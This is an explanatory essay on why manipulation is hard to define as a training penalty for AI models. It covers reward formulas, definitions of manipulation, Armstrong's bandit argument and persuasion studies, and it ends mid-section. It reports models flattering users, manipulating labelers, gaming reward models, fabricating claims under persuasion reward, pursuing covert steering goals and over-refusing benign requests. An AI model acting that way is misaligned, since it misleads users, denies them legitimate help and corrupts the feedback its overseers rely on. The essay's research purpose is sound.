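# Why manipulation of users is hard to define as a training penalty for AI models

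## What a training penalty for manipulation has to do

Manipulating someone ordinarily means getting them to believe or do something by bypassing their judgment. Developers of conversational AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude want their models to avoid this, and one tool they can use is a training penalty. During training, the developer reduces the model's reward whenever an output shows an unwanted behavior, and the model gradually produces that behavior less. This method suits behaviors that a program or a reader can recognize, such as opening every reply with the same word. Manipulation is harder to recognize because honest advice also changes what people believe and do, often in much the same words.

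OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, commits the company to keeping its models out of targeted or large-scale manipulation. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". It counts evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments as legitimate, along with appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses. A thoughtful person can apply such a description case by case, but a penalty needs a number for every reply, so somebody has to write an operationalization, a rule that turns the concept into something measurable from available data.

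### How a penalty enters training

A language model begins as a program that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which each of the model's outputs gets a score and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the best-known version of this method, describes three steps. The developer first trains the model to answer questions. People then pick which of two answers they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant toward higher scores.

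Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the score of a reply y to a prompt x, the probability that a person prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that scores one point higher than the other has a chance of about 73%. The score therefore summarizes which replies people chose without recording their reasons.

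A penalty changes the quantity that the algorithm maximizes:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · M(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and y is the model's reply. The task reward r(x, y) measures how well the reply does the job, whether the score comes from a reward model or some other check. The manipulation score M(x, y) measures how manipulative the reply is. The developer sets λ (lambda), a positive weight that determines how many points of task reward are subtracted for each point of manipulation. R is the reward left after this subtraction.

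This form is standard. Lambert uses it for the general case, where the most common penalty measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give a closer example in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained one model to reply to patients as a counselor and another to write stories, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward model's score for each unwanted habit that a judge model found in the reply. These were habits like stacking several questions into one, so the work didn't test a penalty on manipulation, but such a penalty would use the same method.

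Suppose a flattering reply earns a task reward of 2.0 and a plain one earns 1.7. If the weight λ is 0.5, and M is 1 for the flattering reply and 0 for the plain one, the totals are 1.5 and 1.7, so training now favors the plain reply. If the flattering reply had earned 2.4, its total would be 1.9, and training would still favor it. If the judge wrongly flags the plain reply as well, both replies lose 0.5, and the flattering reply keeps the lead it had before the penalty.

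That last case applies generally to a widely used family of algorithms. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method that Baldo and colleagues built on, the model writes a group of replies to the same prompt (sixteen in their runs), and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. A penalty that falls equally on all sixteen lowers each score and the average by the same amount, so it cancels out. M can therefore affect training only if it differs between replies to the same prompt, and the more manipulative replies have to receive the larger penalties.

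The cheapest source of M is a rule, such as a program that counts phrases like "only today" or "you'll regret it". People can also read replies and mark the manipulative ones, but this is slow and costly. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference judgment costs around a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Developers can get more use out of human labels by training a classifier on them, which then scores replies that nobody has read. They can also give a general-purpose language model a written description of manipulation and have it judge each reply. A judge is any person or model that reads outputs and labels them in this way. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments have little noise and more bias. For a penalty, bias is probably the bigger worry, since random errors tend to average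 out over thousands of replies and consistent errors do not.

### Why developers want such a penalty

The case for a penalty is that when the task reward depends on how a person reacts, a model can increase it through anything that improves the reaction, not just better answers. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, argue that without constraints, models trained on human feedback likely have an incentive to win the labelers' approval by any means available. They discuss the example of the authoritative tone that language models often take even when they are wrong. Labelers may have been misled by that tone into approving wrong answers, which would have taught the models to keep using it. Lambert gives a cruder case from April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely flattering. When a user said they felt like both a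 god and a prophet, it answered that this was "incredibly powerful". Such flattery does not count as manipulation under every definition, but researchers have since produced clearer cases of manipulation in experiments by training models on approval.

The DeepMind paper *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) warned that a badly specified training process could reward feedback tampering, in which a model manipulates a person into giving it more positive feedback. It also proposed using people's preferences to teach a model that manipulative language reduces its reward, a remedy close to the penalized reward above. The paper noted that this requires the labeler not to be manipulated. If a reply successfully misleads the labeler, the labeler sees nothing wrong, marks the reply as good, and M is zero. Labelers catch clumsy attempts, so M is least accurate for the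 most effective manipulation.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that someone other than the person talking to the model might evaluate it. That should help when the model's influence builds up over a long conversation, through sympathy or dependence. It helps less with a single confident paragraph that would fool most readers.

### What the word covers

In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) writes that philosophers still lack a broad theory of manipulation, and places it alongside the related concepts of deception, coercion and rational persuasion.

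Deception means causing someone to believe something the speaker thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator can also use true statements, for instance by mentioning recent plane crashes to keep someone off a flight. Coercion, such as a threat, leaves a person's reasoning intact and narrows their options until only one is acceptable. Persuasion is the broadest of these terms and can cover any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Rational* persuasion, the kind usually contrasted with manipulation, gives people facts and reasons that they can examine and reject.

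Manipulation is not always easy to identify. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body add no new information and appeal to fear, yet many people would hesitate to call them manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* adds that whether a tactic is manipulative can depend on its goal, so making someone feel guilty for preferring a seriously immoral act may not be manipulation. Here, "influence" means any effect of a model's output on what a user believes, wants, feels or does, good or bad. "Counsel" means acceptable influence, such as explaining, informing and advising.

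Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions and found that they draw on four notions:

- An incentive exists when influencing the user in some way raises the model's reward in training. The model may or may not learn to act on it.
- Intent is present when the system produces an output because of the effect the output will have. Several formal definitions compete.
- Covertness is the degree to which the user is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them.
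- Harm is damage to the user, which on some accounts includes the bypassing of their judgment even when the result is good for them.

Definitions of manipulation differ in what they require. Under the definition Kenton and colleagues proposed, a model's message is manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the model, for instance through higher reward, and does so because the message bypassed their deliberation, put them in a faulty state of mind or pressured them. This definition includes something like an incentive but deliberately omits intent. Kenton and colleagues concede that it may be too broad, since it can include a story that plays on the reader's emotions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster (2026)* instead bases its definition on covertness, with an AI system covertly steering a user toward an objective that is hidden from them.

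Definitions of manipulation also differ in what harm they require. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates process harm, where a person's reasoning is undermined, from outcome harm, where the person's beliefs or behavior change in a way that goes against their interests. In this account, manipulation always involves process harm but only sometimes outcome harm. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A developer who took M from the Act would therefore penalize far fewer replies than one who took it from the study.

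### One example and four demands

In a hypothetical case, a user who keeps 20% of their savings in a risky fund asks an assistant whether to hold more. The assistant sends a short, accurate reply about the fund, and the user reads it and moves to 50%. Two different assistants could send this same reply, word for word, one because it informs the user and the other because it earns approval.

Many people would call the first reply advice and be uneasy about the second. The approval-seeking assistant had an incentive, and perhaps an intent, to influence the user, who can see neither. It is unclear whether either reply would cause harm, since putting 50% in a risky fund may suit someone thirty years from retirement but ruin someone who needs the money next spring. A usable manipulation score has to handle cases like this one, and it should meet four requirements.

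The penalty must be computable from data the trainer has. Baldo and colleagues scored 512 replies at each of 200 training steps, roughly 100,000 in a run, and chose a small judge model to keep up the pace. For each reply, a trainer can have the prompt, the reply's text, any reasoning the model wrote beforehand, and the model's inner workings, but not the user's thoughts. The standard setup that Lambert describes has no live user, because the prompts come from a stored dataset and the exchange ends with the model's reply.

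The score must also distinguish manipulation from advice. Carroll and colleagues mention software that picks the order of math exercises for students. Its whole purpose is to change what students believe, so a penalty on all influence would make it useless. Safety training has seen similar mistakes. In 2023 some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, apparently because of the word. Lambert fairly blames the developers' data guidelines and deployment settings more than the training method, but users were refused help either way.

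The answers must also be stable across judges and settings. If one judge calls the savings reply manipulative and another calls it helpful, the model learns the preferences of whichever judge the developer used. Baldo and colleagues cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly even when they rate model responses with a shared, calibrated rubric. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and found that results differed between countries and between topics. A score checked on American health questions may therefore not work for Indian financial ones. They also found that how often the model used manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, did not consistently predict how much it changed people's minds or behavior.

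Finally, the score must stay accurate once a model is optimized against it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Baldo and colleagues saw this happen with the task reward. When they trained their counseling model on the reward model alone, its reward score kept rising while its result on a separate test of counseling quality peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. M is also part of the reward, so a model can raise its total by finding manipulative replies that the judge misses. Their penalties did keep working, and the penalized model finished at 3.80 on the same test. But they could add penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model read a sample of 32 replies, looked for new habits and could add a penalty for one of them. This works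 as long as the habit shows in the text.

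## Why a change in the user's mind cannot be what is penalized

The simplest candidate for M is the size of the change that a conversation makes in the user. Let b₀ be something the user believes, wants or plans before the conversation, measured on a numerical scale, and let b₁ be the same thing afterward. Then:

M = |b₁ − b₀|

The user in the savings example held 20% in the risky fund before reading the reply and 50% afterward, so M is 30 points.

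This score has some appeal because it requires no theory of manipulation and would register a tactic that nobody had thought to list. A trainer cannot observe the user's thoughts, but can survey people before and after many conversations and train a model to predict how far a given reply will move them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a large study of how chatbots change political opinions, describes such a model. It was trained on 56,283 conversations and used to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. The same kind of prediction could serve as M.

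The trouble is that this M measures influence, and counsel is influence too.

### Counting all influence as manipulation

Carroll and colleagues cite work on recommender systems by Zhu and colleagues that equates manipulation with "any significant change in preference". They also describe a slightly narrower proposal, from Evans and Kasirzadeh among others, to count all intentional influence as manipulation, even if it is harmless. Under either rule, the developer does not have to decide which changes are good for people, a decision Carroll and colleagues expect to be politically fraught.

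The math tutor example shows how penalizing changes in belief also penalizes good teaching. Suppose a student thinks that (a + b)² equals a² + b², and the model writes sixteen explanations of the mistake. The clearest one changes the student's belief the most, so it receives the largest penalty, while a muddled one that doesn't change the belief receives none. With a small penalty weight λ, the task reward would still outweigh the penalty on the clear explanation, but the penalty would also do little against a manipulative reply that scores well on the task.

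People can also consent to influence, as Carroll and colleagues point out, for instance by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. A developer could exempt changes that the user requested, and the tutor would then avoid the penalty. The exemption does not help with the savings example, because the user asked whether to hold more of the fund and so invited influence from whichever assistant answered. People who consent in advance are also predicting that they will welcome the change. Some people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them, as one reader noted in the discussion under Byrnes (2026), *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on whether anyone can define manipulation precisely enough to build the concept into an AI.

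Another option is to make the model indifferent to what the user concludes, so that it only supplies information. Byrnes sees a lot in favor of this idea but rejects it, arguing that nobody can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and works out a better way to put the point. This requires planning how to change the listener's beliefs, which are hard to separate from desires. Byrnes is writing about a hypothetical future AI modeled on the brain, but a chatbot does the same kind of work when it answers a confused user's follow-up questions.

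### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, went through the obvious ways to separate manipulation from explanation other than by the size of the change. He concluded that there is no boundary between the two, although explanation does differ from extreme manipulation.

Almost any AI with a goal has some reason to influence people, either because it needs them to do something or because its goal includes their state of mind. Even a benevolent AI would at least want people to be happy rather than miserable. Having a reason to influence people therefore does not distinguish bad systems from good ones.

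Armstrong also points out that a well-meaning AI will simplify when it explains something important to a person who knows much less. It will leave out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, stress what helps the person follow, and play down what would only confuse them. A smart manipulator uses all of these methods too. An assistant's reply would read the same whether it left out the fund's fee structure because the user would get lost in it or because the fees would put the user off.

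Truthfulness doesn't separate them either. True statements were enough in the plane-crash example, and a speaker can tell the whole truth and still mislead a listener by choosing the order. Evidence from actual conversations suggests that persuaders seldom mislead with true statements alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports on AI and human persuaders who tried to get people to choose particular answers. False statements appeared in 51% of the AI conversations and 49% of the human ones, and misleading but technically true statements appeared in 37% and 25%, respectively. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones, so a check for falsehoods would have flagged nearly every conversation that contained misleading but true statements.

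But a penalty on falsehoods would push a model away from that pattern, and technically true statements are harder to penalize reliably. Human and AI judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.36, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Armstrong thinks the only remaining difference is whether the listener ends up with a better understanding. But Armstrong worries that understanding is hard to measure, and that rewarding it would train the AI to aim at a particular state of the listener's mind, which looks like rewarding manipulation.

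The second worry is weaker than it sounds. A teacher also aims to produce a state of mind in the student, and someone in the discussion asked Armstrong whether that made every teacher a manipulator. Armstrong himself concedes that people normally judge manipulation by its means, not its end result. If teachers and manipulators both aim at mental states, that aim can't be what makes manipulation wrong. The choice of which mental state to reward is therefore crucial, and "better understanding" is not specific enough.

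### True information that leads to a worse choice

One reply to Armstrong showed this with a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player chooses between two slot machines, or "arms", without knowing their average payouts. The player expects the first arm to pay 1 on average and the second to pay 2. The true averages are 1/2 and 2/3, so both estimates are too high. But the estimates are in the right order, so the player still chooses the better arm, the second.

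An informant now shows the player a series of genuine payouts from the second arm and says nothing about the first. To see how the player's estimate moves, suppose that the player gives their initial guess the same weight as one observed payout, and that the observed payouts average exactly 2/3. After n of them, the estimate for the second arm is:

(2 + n · 2/3) / (1 + n)

After three payouts this equals 1, the same as the untouched estimate for the first arm. After four it is about 0.93, and the player switches to the first arm. With more data the estimate settles near 2/3, which is correct, but the player confidently chooses an arm that pays 1/2. Every statement was true and the player's beliefs about the machines have become more accurate, yet each play now earns 1/6 less on average.

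The table compares three things the informant could do, assuming enough data for the estimates to settle. The second column adds up how far the two estimates move, and the third adds up how far they remain from the truth.

| Data shown to the player | Change in estimates | Remaining error | Arm chosen | True average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11/6 | Second | 2/3 |
| Second arm only | 4/3 | 1/2 | First | 1/2 |
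| Both arms | 11/6 | 0 | Second | 2/3 |

In this case, a penalty on belief change would punish the complete and honest account more than the one-sided account, because the complete account moves the player's estimates more. A reward for better understanding would rank the complete account first, but it would also rank the one-sided account above silence, even though silence would have left the player better off than the one-sided account did.

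A penalty on changed choices does better here, since only the one-sided account makes the player switch arms. But it fails if the player's starting estimates are reversed, at 2 for the first arm and 1 for the second. Complete data then makes the player switch from the worse arm to the better one, so the model is penalized for a message that helped the player.

A player who can keep playing will recover. Three payouts from the first arm that average 1/2 bring its estimate down to 0.625, below 2/3, and the player switches back. Many decisions people bring to an assistant can't be retried like this. Suppose the savings user is too optimistic about both the risky fund and the index fund that holds the rest of their money. An assistant could accurately report how disappointing the index fund has been and say nothing about the risky fund. The user may lose the money before learning what the risky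 fund really returns.

### Objections to the argument

One participant objected to Armstrong that teachers do seem to measure understanding, using ordinary tests. A developer could quiz users after a conversation, or quiz a simulated user. This would work for questions with a known answer, such as what the fund charges or how much it lost in its worst year. It would also catch the bandit player's mistake if the quiz asked about both arms, but the player would get full marks on a quiz about the second arm alone. For the quiz to be useful, somebody therefore has to decide first which facts matter to the user's choice, and on a question like how much risk to take, deciding that is most of the work of giving advice.

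Armstrong answered that people disagree about what counts as education. Some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination. Greater understanding also tends to change people's values, for example by making them more individualist and less respectful of tradition. Armstrong mostly welcomes these changes, but can see why people with different values would object. On this view, one can tell teaching from manipulation only by using some of one's own values.

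The same participant suggested that defining a good explanation might be easier than defining every kind of manipulation. Similarly, computer security engineers often find it safer to list what a system permits and reject everything else than to list what it forbids. To explain something well, an AI could, for example, estimate what the user already believes and wants, then share the facts that should most improve the user's decisions, which are those with the greatest value of information.

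This approach is more promising, but the bandit example is a problem for it too. The value of information is an expected value, calculated from the listener's beliefs before the facts arrive. By that standard, more data about the second arm can never be bad, because the player considers many results possible and some of them would improve the choice. The informant, however, already knows the result and can see that it will hurt the player. To rule out the one-sided message, the score would have to use the true payouts and the player's real interests. Payouts are easy to look up in a made-up game, but a trainer rarely has their equivalent for a user's life. Even then, as another reply pointed out, harm to the listener is not a reliable sign of manipulation, since telling someone a true fact that only makes them sadder doesn't seem manipulative. Armstrong accepted that explanation could be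 defined, but was not confident that anyone could define explanation free of manipulation.

The person whose question prompted Armstrong's argument made a more basic objection: it shows only that naive attempts to specify manipulation fail. It is hard to argue convincingly that no specification exists. The objection is correct, and Armstrong's argument is best read as a list of measures that don't work. Byrnes, who reviewed a longer list, suspects that no precise definition useful for AI alignment exists, but offers this only as a guess. Whether or not one exists, a developer who wants to train a model now needs a particular formula for the penalty.

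### Penalizing changed values only

A narrower version of the score would count only changes in what the user ultimately cares about, not changes in belief. Byrnes discusses such a proposal by Max Harms, who also knows of no formal way to tell counsel from manipulation. As a stopgap, Harms would penalize an AI for any change in a person's values from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy.

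Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the proposal concerns ultimate values, not the plans that serve them. An AI could still tell a person that the store is closed, which would lead them to drop their plan to go there. But it should not use intense stories about the suffering of pigs to change how much the person cares about pigs. Byrnes conceded that the objection might have been overstated.

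The distinction exempts much ordinary advice, including most of what a math tutor does, but it also exempts most deception. Someone who lies about the store's opening hours changes the listener's plan but not their values. The same is true of the informant in the bandit example, because the listener wants high payouts throughout. The savings user may also want the same comfortable retirement before and after the reply, and then M is zero no matter what the assistant did to get the money moved.

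Another reader of Byrnes's essay proposed a separate rule for each kind of change. An AI would need explicit consent to change someone's preferences, but would only need to be honest when changing their predictions. These rules would prohibit the lie about the store, but they would still allow the one-sided informant, who reported only real payouts.

### What moves people in practice

These examples are invented, and a penalty on persuasive effect might still be worthwhile if the replies that most change real people's minds were mainly manipulative. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the best test of this so far. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation,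 which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

The effects were large for a short chat. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5. Among participants from the first experiment who were contacted a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Models have probably become more persuasive since. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

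To find out what made the models persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned them one of eight sets of instructions. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, the largest for any instruction. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, was less effective than the simple instruction. Tailoring the conversation to what the researchers knew about the participant added less than half a point.

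Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and the persuasive effect was 0.77, but the uncertainty range is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because only eight instructions were compared. In a broader analysis of all the experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

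Some of the claims were false, so the study doesn't simply show that facts persuade people. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and the more persuasive setups were generally less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the March GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That works out to roughly twice as many true claims and four times as many false ones in the fact-heavy conversations.

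The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told the model Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims than it did under the ordinary facts-and-evidence instruction, but its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation for the falsehoods is that a model pressed for more and more facts starts to run out of good ones.

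A penalty on persuasive effect would therefore be largest for replies full of information. It would be about 27% larger for models told to use facts and evidence than for models simply told to be persuasive, and the gap with moral reframing would be larger still. The penalty might improve accuracy indirectly, by making the model say less. But it would have penalized the Llama model slightly less for fabricating on purpose than for arguing from evidence. A developer worried about false claims would do better to check the claims. These models were all arguing for an assigned position, so the study doesn't show how much a neutral adviser moves people, but there is no obvious reason facts would matter less when the user has asked for them.

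*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which fabrication looks more effective. A language model acted as the prosecutor in historical London criminal trials and was rewarded for how far it raised a juror's estimate of the probability of conviction. The juror was another language model. When the juror's estimate started at 10%, the prosecutor went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six after a hundred steps of training.

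Wei and colleagues then checked 8,800 transcripts for 42 persuasion strategies, 31 acceptable and 11 not, and measured how strongly each was associated with a higher final estimate, controlling for the strength of the case and the setup of the run. False information, misrepresentation and pressure to adopt a belief had some of the strongest associations. These results may apply more to AI jurors than to people, who were no more persuaded when Llama made things up. In this setting, the size of the shift in the juror's estimate is some evidence of manipulation, but logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. Subtracting the shift from the prosecutor's reward would discourage it from making a good case as well as from lying.

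## Why the wording of a reply does not settle the matter

A developer could look for manipulation in the reply itself instead of measuring what the reply does to the user. This works if manipulation has a behavioral signature, meaning a feature of the output that is present when the model manipulates and absent when it does not. If a proposed signature also appears in good advice, the penalty discourages good advice, and if some manipulation lacks the signature, the penalty misses that manipulation.

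The two assistants in the savings example sent identical replies, so nothing in the text could distinguish them. But exact matches may be rare, and a feature that usually identifies manipulation correctly might still be worth penalizing. One candidate is a list of manipulative cues that a judge can look for in the text. Another is covertness, which also depends on what the user notices.

### Lists of manipulative cues

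A manipulative cue is a feature of the text that counts as a sign of manipulation, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists 37 features that can make a generative model persuasive and sorts them into six groups. One group, called manipulative strategies, includes threats, scapegoating, pressure to conform and gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality). Another covers ways of arranging a choice, such as cherry-picking the facts.

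The list also includes politeness, praise and remembering what the user said earlier. It describes persuasion in general. El-Sayed and colleagues rate deception and manipulative strategies as the riskiest groups of features and personalization as the least risky. A penalty on all 37 features would make a model ruder and more forgetful. Picking out the bad ones is difficult because, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede, the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits to get a client to exercise and also shames the client about their body.

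For their 2026 experiments, Akbulut and colleagues consulted outside experts about which cues most threaten people's ability to deliberate, then narrowed the list to eight. The table summarizes their definitions, and its last column gives invented examples of honest replies that a judge could easily flag.

| Cue | Definition in brief | Honest reply that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| False promises | Tempting someone with a reward that is very unlikely to materialize | "Most people who finish this course pass the exam." |
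| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing limited time or supply | "Enrollment closes on Friday." |
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that they acted wrongly or caused harm | "Your joke probably hurt her." |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones | "Mixing those two cleaners can kill you." |
| Doubt in environment | Raising questions about information from other people or institutions | "That email isn't really from your bank." |
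| Doubt in perception | Questioning someone's views, abilities or memory | "You have the date wrong." |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an out-group negative traits, or blaming someone unfairly | "The manufacturer hid the defect." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of a group or society | "Guests usually wear black to a funeral." |

Some of these definitions include a condition about the facts. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, and blame counts only if it is unfair. A graphic smoking warning therefore doesn't count if it is accurate. But to check its accuracy, the judge needs information about the dangers of smoking that the wording alone doesn't provide. Any competent judge model has that information, but it may have much less about a particular user's symptoms or investments.

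Other definitions have no such condition. Telling a user they have the date wrong does question their memory, and exposing a fake email does raise doubts about information they received. A judge that applied these definitions literally would penalize both replies.

Cue lists also miss some manipulation. Someone can keep a friend off a flight by citing true reports of plane crashes, without any exaggeration, promise or appeal to guilt. This is manipulative because they picked those reports and left out all the flights that landed safely. El-Sayed and colleagues did list cherry-picking, but it isn't among the eight cues of 2026. Cherry-picking would also be hard to score from the text, because it consists of what the reply leaves out.

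Framing raises a different problem. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A doctor has to give one of these figures, or at least give one first, so any answer frames the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers conclude that choosing a frame on purpose can't be manipulative. The encyclopedia rejects this with the case of a passenger on a crowded subway car who can't avoid bumping into people and uses that as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The shove is wrong because it is deliberate, and a doctor's deliberate choice between two accurate figures could be wrong for the same reason.

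A defender of cue lists can reply that no single cue needs to be decisive. Cohen, for one, thinks that manipulation is a cluster concept: cases resemble one another to varying degrees, and no set of conditions is both necessary and sufficient. That would suit a weighted sum:

M(x, y) = w₁c₁(x, y) + w₂c₂(x, y) + … + w₈c₈(x, y)

Each c is 1 if the reply contains that cue and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is that cue's weight. To set the weights, a developer needs either evidence of how the cues affect people or labels from readers who can recognize manipulation.

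### What the cues did to people

The nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues provide evidence of the first kind. In the public policy experiments, participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more. They could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

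The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The control group turned over "flip cards" with short arguments that favored one option. The other two groups chatted for at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had the covert goal of moving the participant toward one option. Under explicit steering, the researchers instructed the model to use particular manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive the participant or invent information.

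A judge model then checked every reply from the public policy chats for the eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

The next table shows how many participants changed their minds. "Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or on the favored side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the favored end of the scale. "Reversed" covers people who began on the other side and crossed the midpoint. The percentages are calculated from the study's counts.

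| Topic and change of view | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy, reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy, the model used cues more than three times as often under explicit steering, yet none of the outcomes differed significantly between the two chat groups. About 39% of participants were willing to sign a petition under non-explicit steering and 40% under explicit steering, and 15% donated in both groups. Both kinds of chat changed more views than the flip cards did, but most of the model's persuasiveness didn't depend on the extra cues.

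There were exceptions in the other two domains. Explicit steering strengthened significantly more views in finance, and in health it both strengthened and reversed significantly more. Oddly, non-explicit steering in health strengthened fewer views than the flip cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging, and participants did find it more repetitive there. The health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually effective.

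The judge scored cues only in public policy, because the researchers had checked its accuracy in that domain. The study therefore doesn't show how many more cues the model used in finance and health, where explicit steering made a difference. The cues may explain that difference, but so might something else in the instructions. For example, the study mentions a ban on deception only for non-explicit steering, so false claims may have helped the explicitly steered model.

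The public policy results do not rule out an effect of cues, and a small one fits the data well. Explicit steering had the larger effect in all twelve comparisons between the two chat groups, which covered four outcomes in each of three domains, though the difference was usually less than four percentage points. Each comparison of changed views in public policy involved roughly 500 to 700 people per group, too few to rule out a difference of several points. A small effect would still be a weak basis for a penalty, because a large increase in cues came with little extra influence.

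Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people were more likely to change their views or act on them in conversations containing a particular cue. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in the model's direction, while maligning others and raising doubts about the user's environment correlated with more change in belief. If a developer set the formula's weights to match these correlations, fear and guilt would get negative weights, and the model would earn extra reward for appealing to them.

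The correlations are weak evidence and don't justify setting weights that way. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, and one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for this. They corrected an error in how they had filtered the data, and the results here are the revised ones. The direction of cause is also unclear. A model may use fear and guilt when a participant is already resisting, in which case these cues would be correlated with failure even if they helped a little.

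A principled objection to judging cues by their results is that process harm, the kind done to a person's reasoning, doesn't depend on success, so a failed guilt trip still counts. A developer who accepts this can penalize cues without showing that they change minds. But a score based on these cues still misses a lot. Under non-explicit steering, 91% of replies in public policy contained none of the eight cues, although the model was pursuing a hidden goal throughout. Some of those replies were probably harmless individually, but together they influenced people about as effectively as the replies of the model that used more cues.

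Cue counts seem useful for comparing whole models. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations in which another language model played the user. The judge found cues in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering, 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 1.9% when the model was instructed to help the user decide. An evaluator who reads thousands of replies could easily tell the helpful instructions from the two kinds of steering, but a training penalty must score each reply separately, which is harder. Both steering rates were also more than twice as high as with real participants, so a trainer who relies on simulated users may see a different pattern of cues from the one real users would meet.

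### Whether readers agree on the labels

If the weights can't be based on the effects of cues, they might be based on human labels. Those labels would have to be consistent, which Akbulut and colleagues tested while checking their judge model. They first assembled clear examples of each cue, and of its absence, with labels from two to five professors who study manipulation and related subjects. The judge matched these labels 94.8% of the time.

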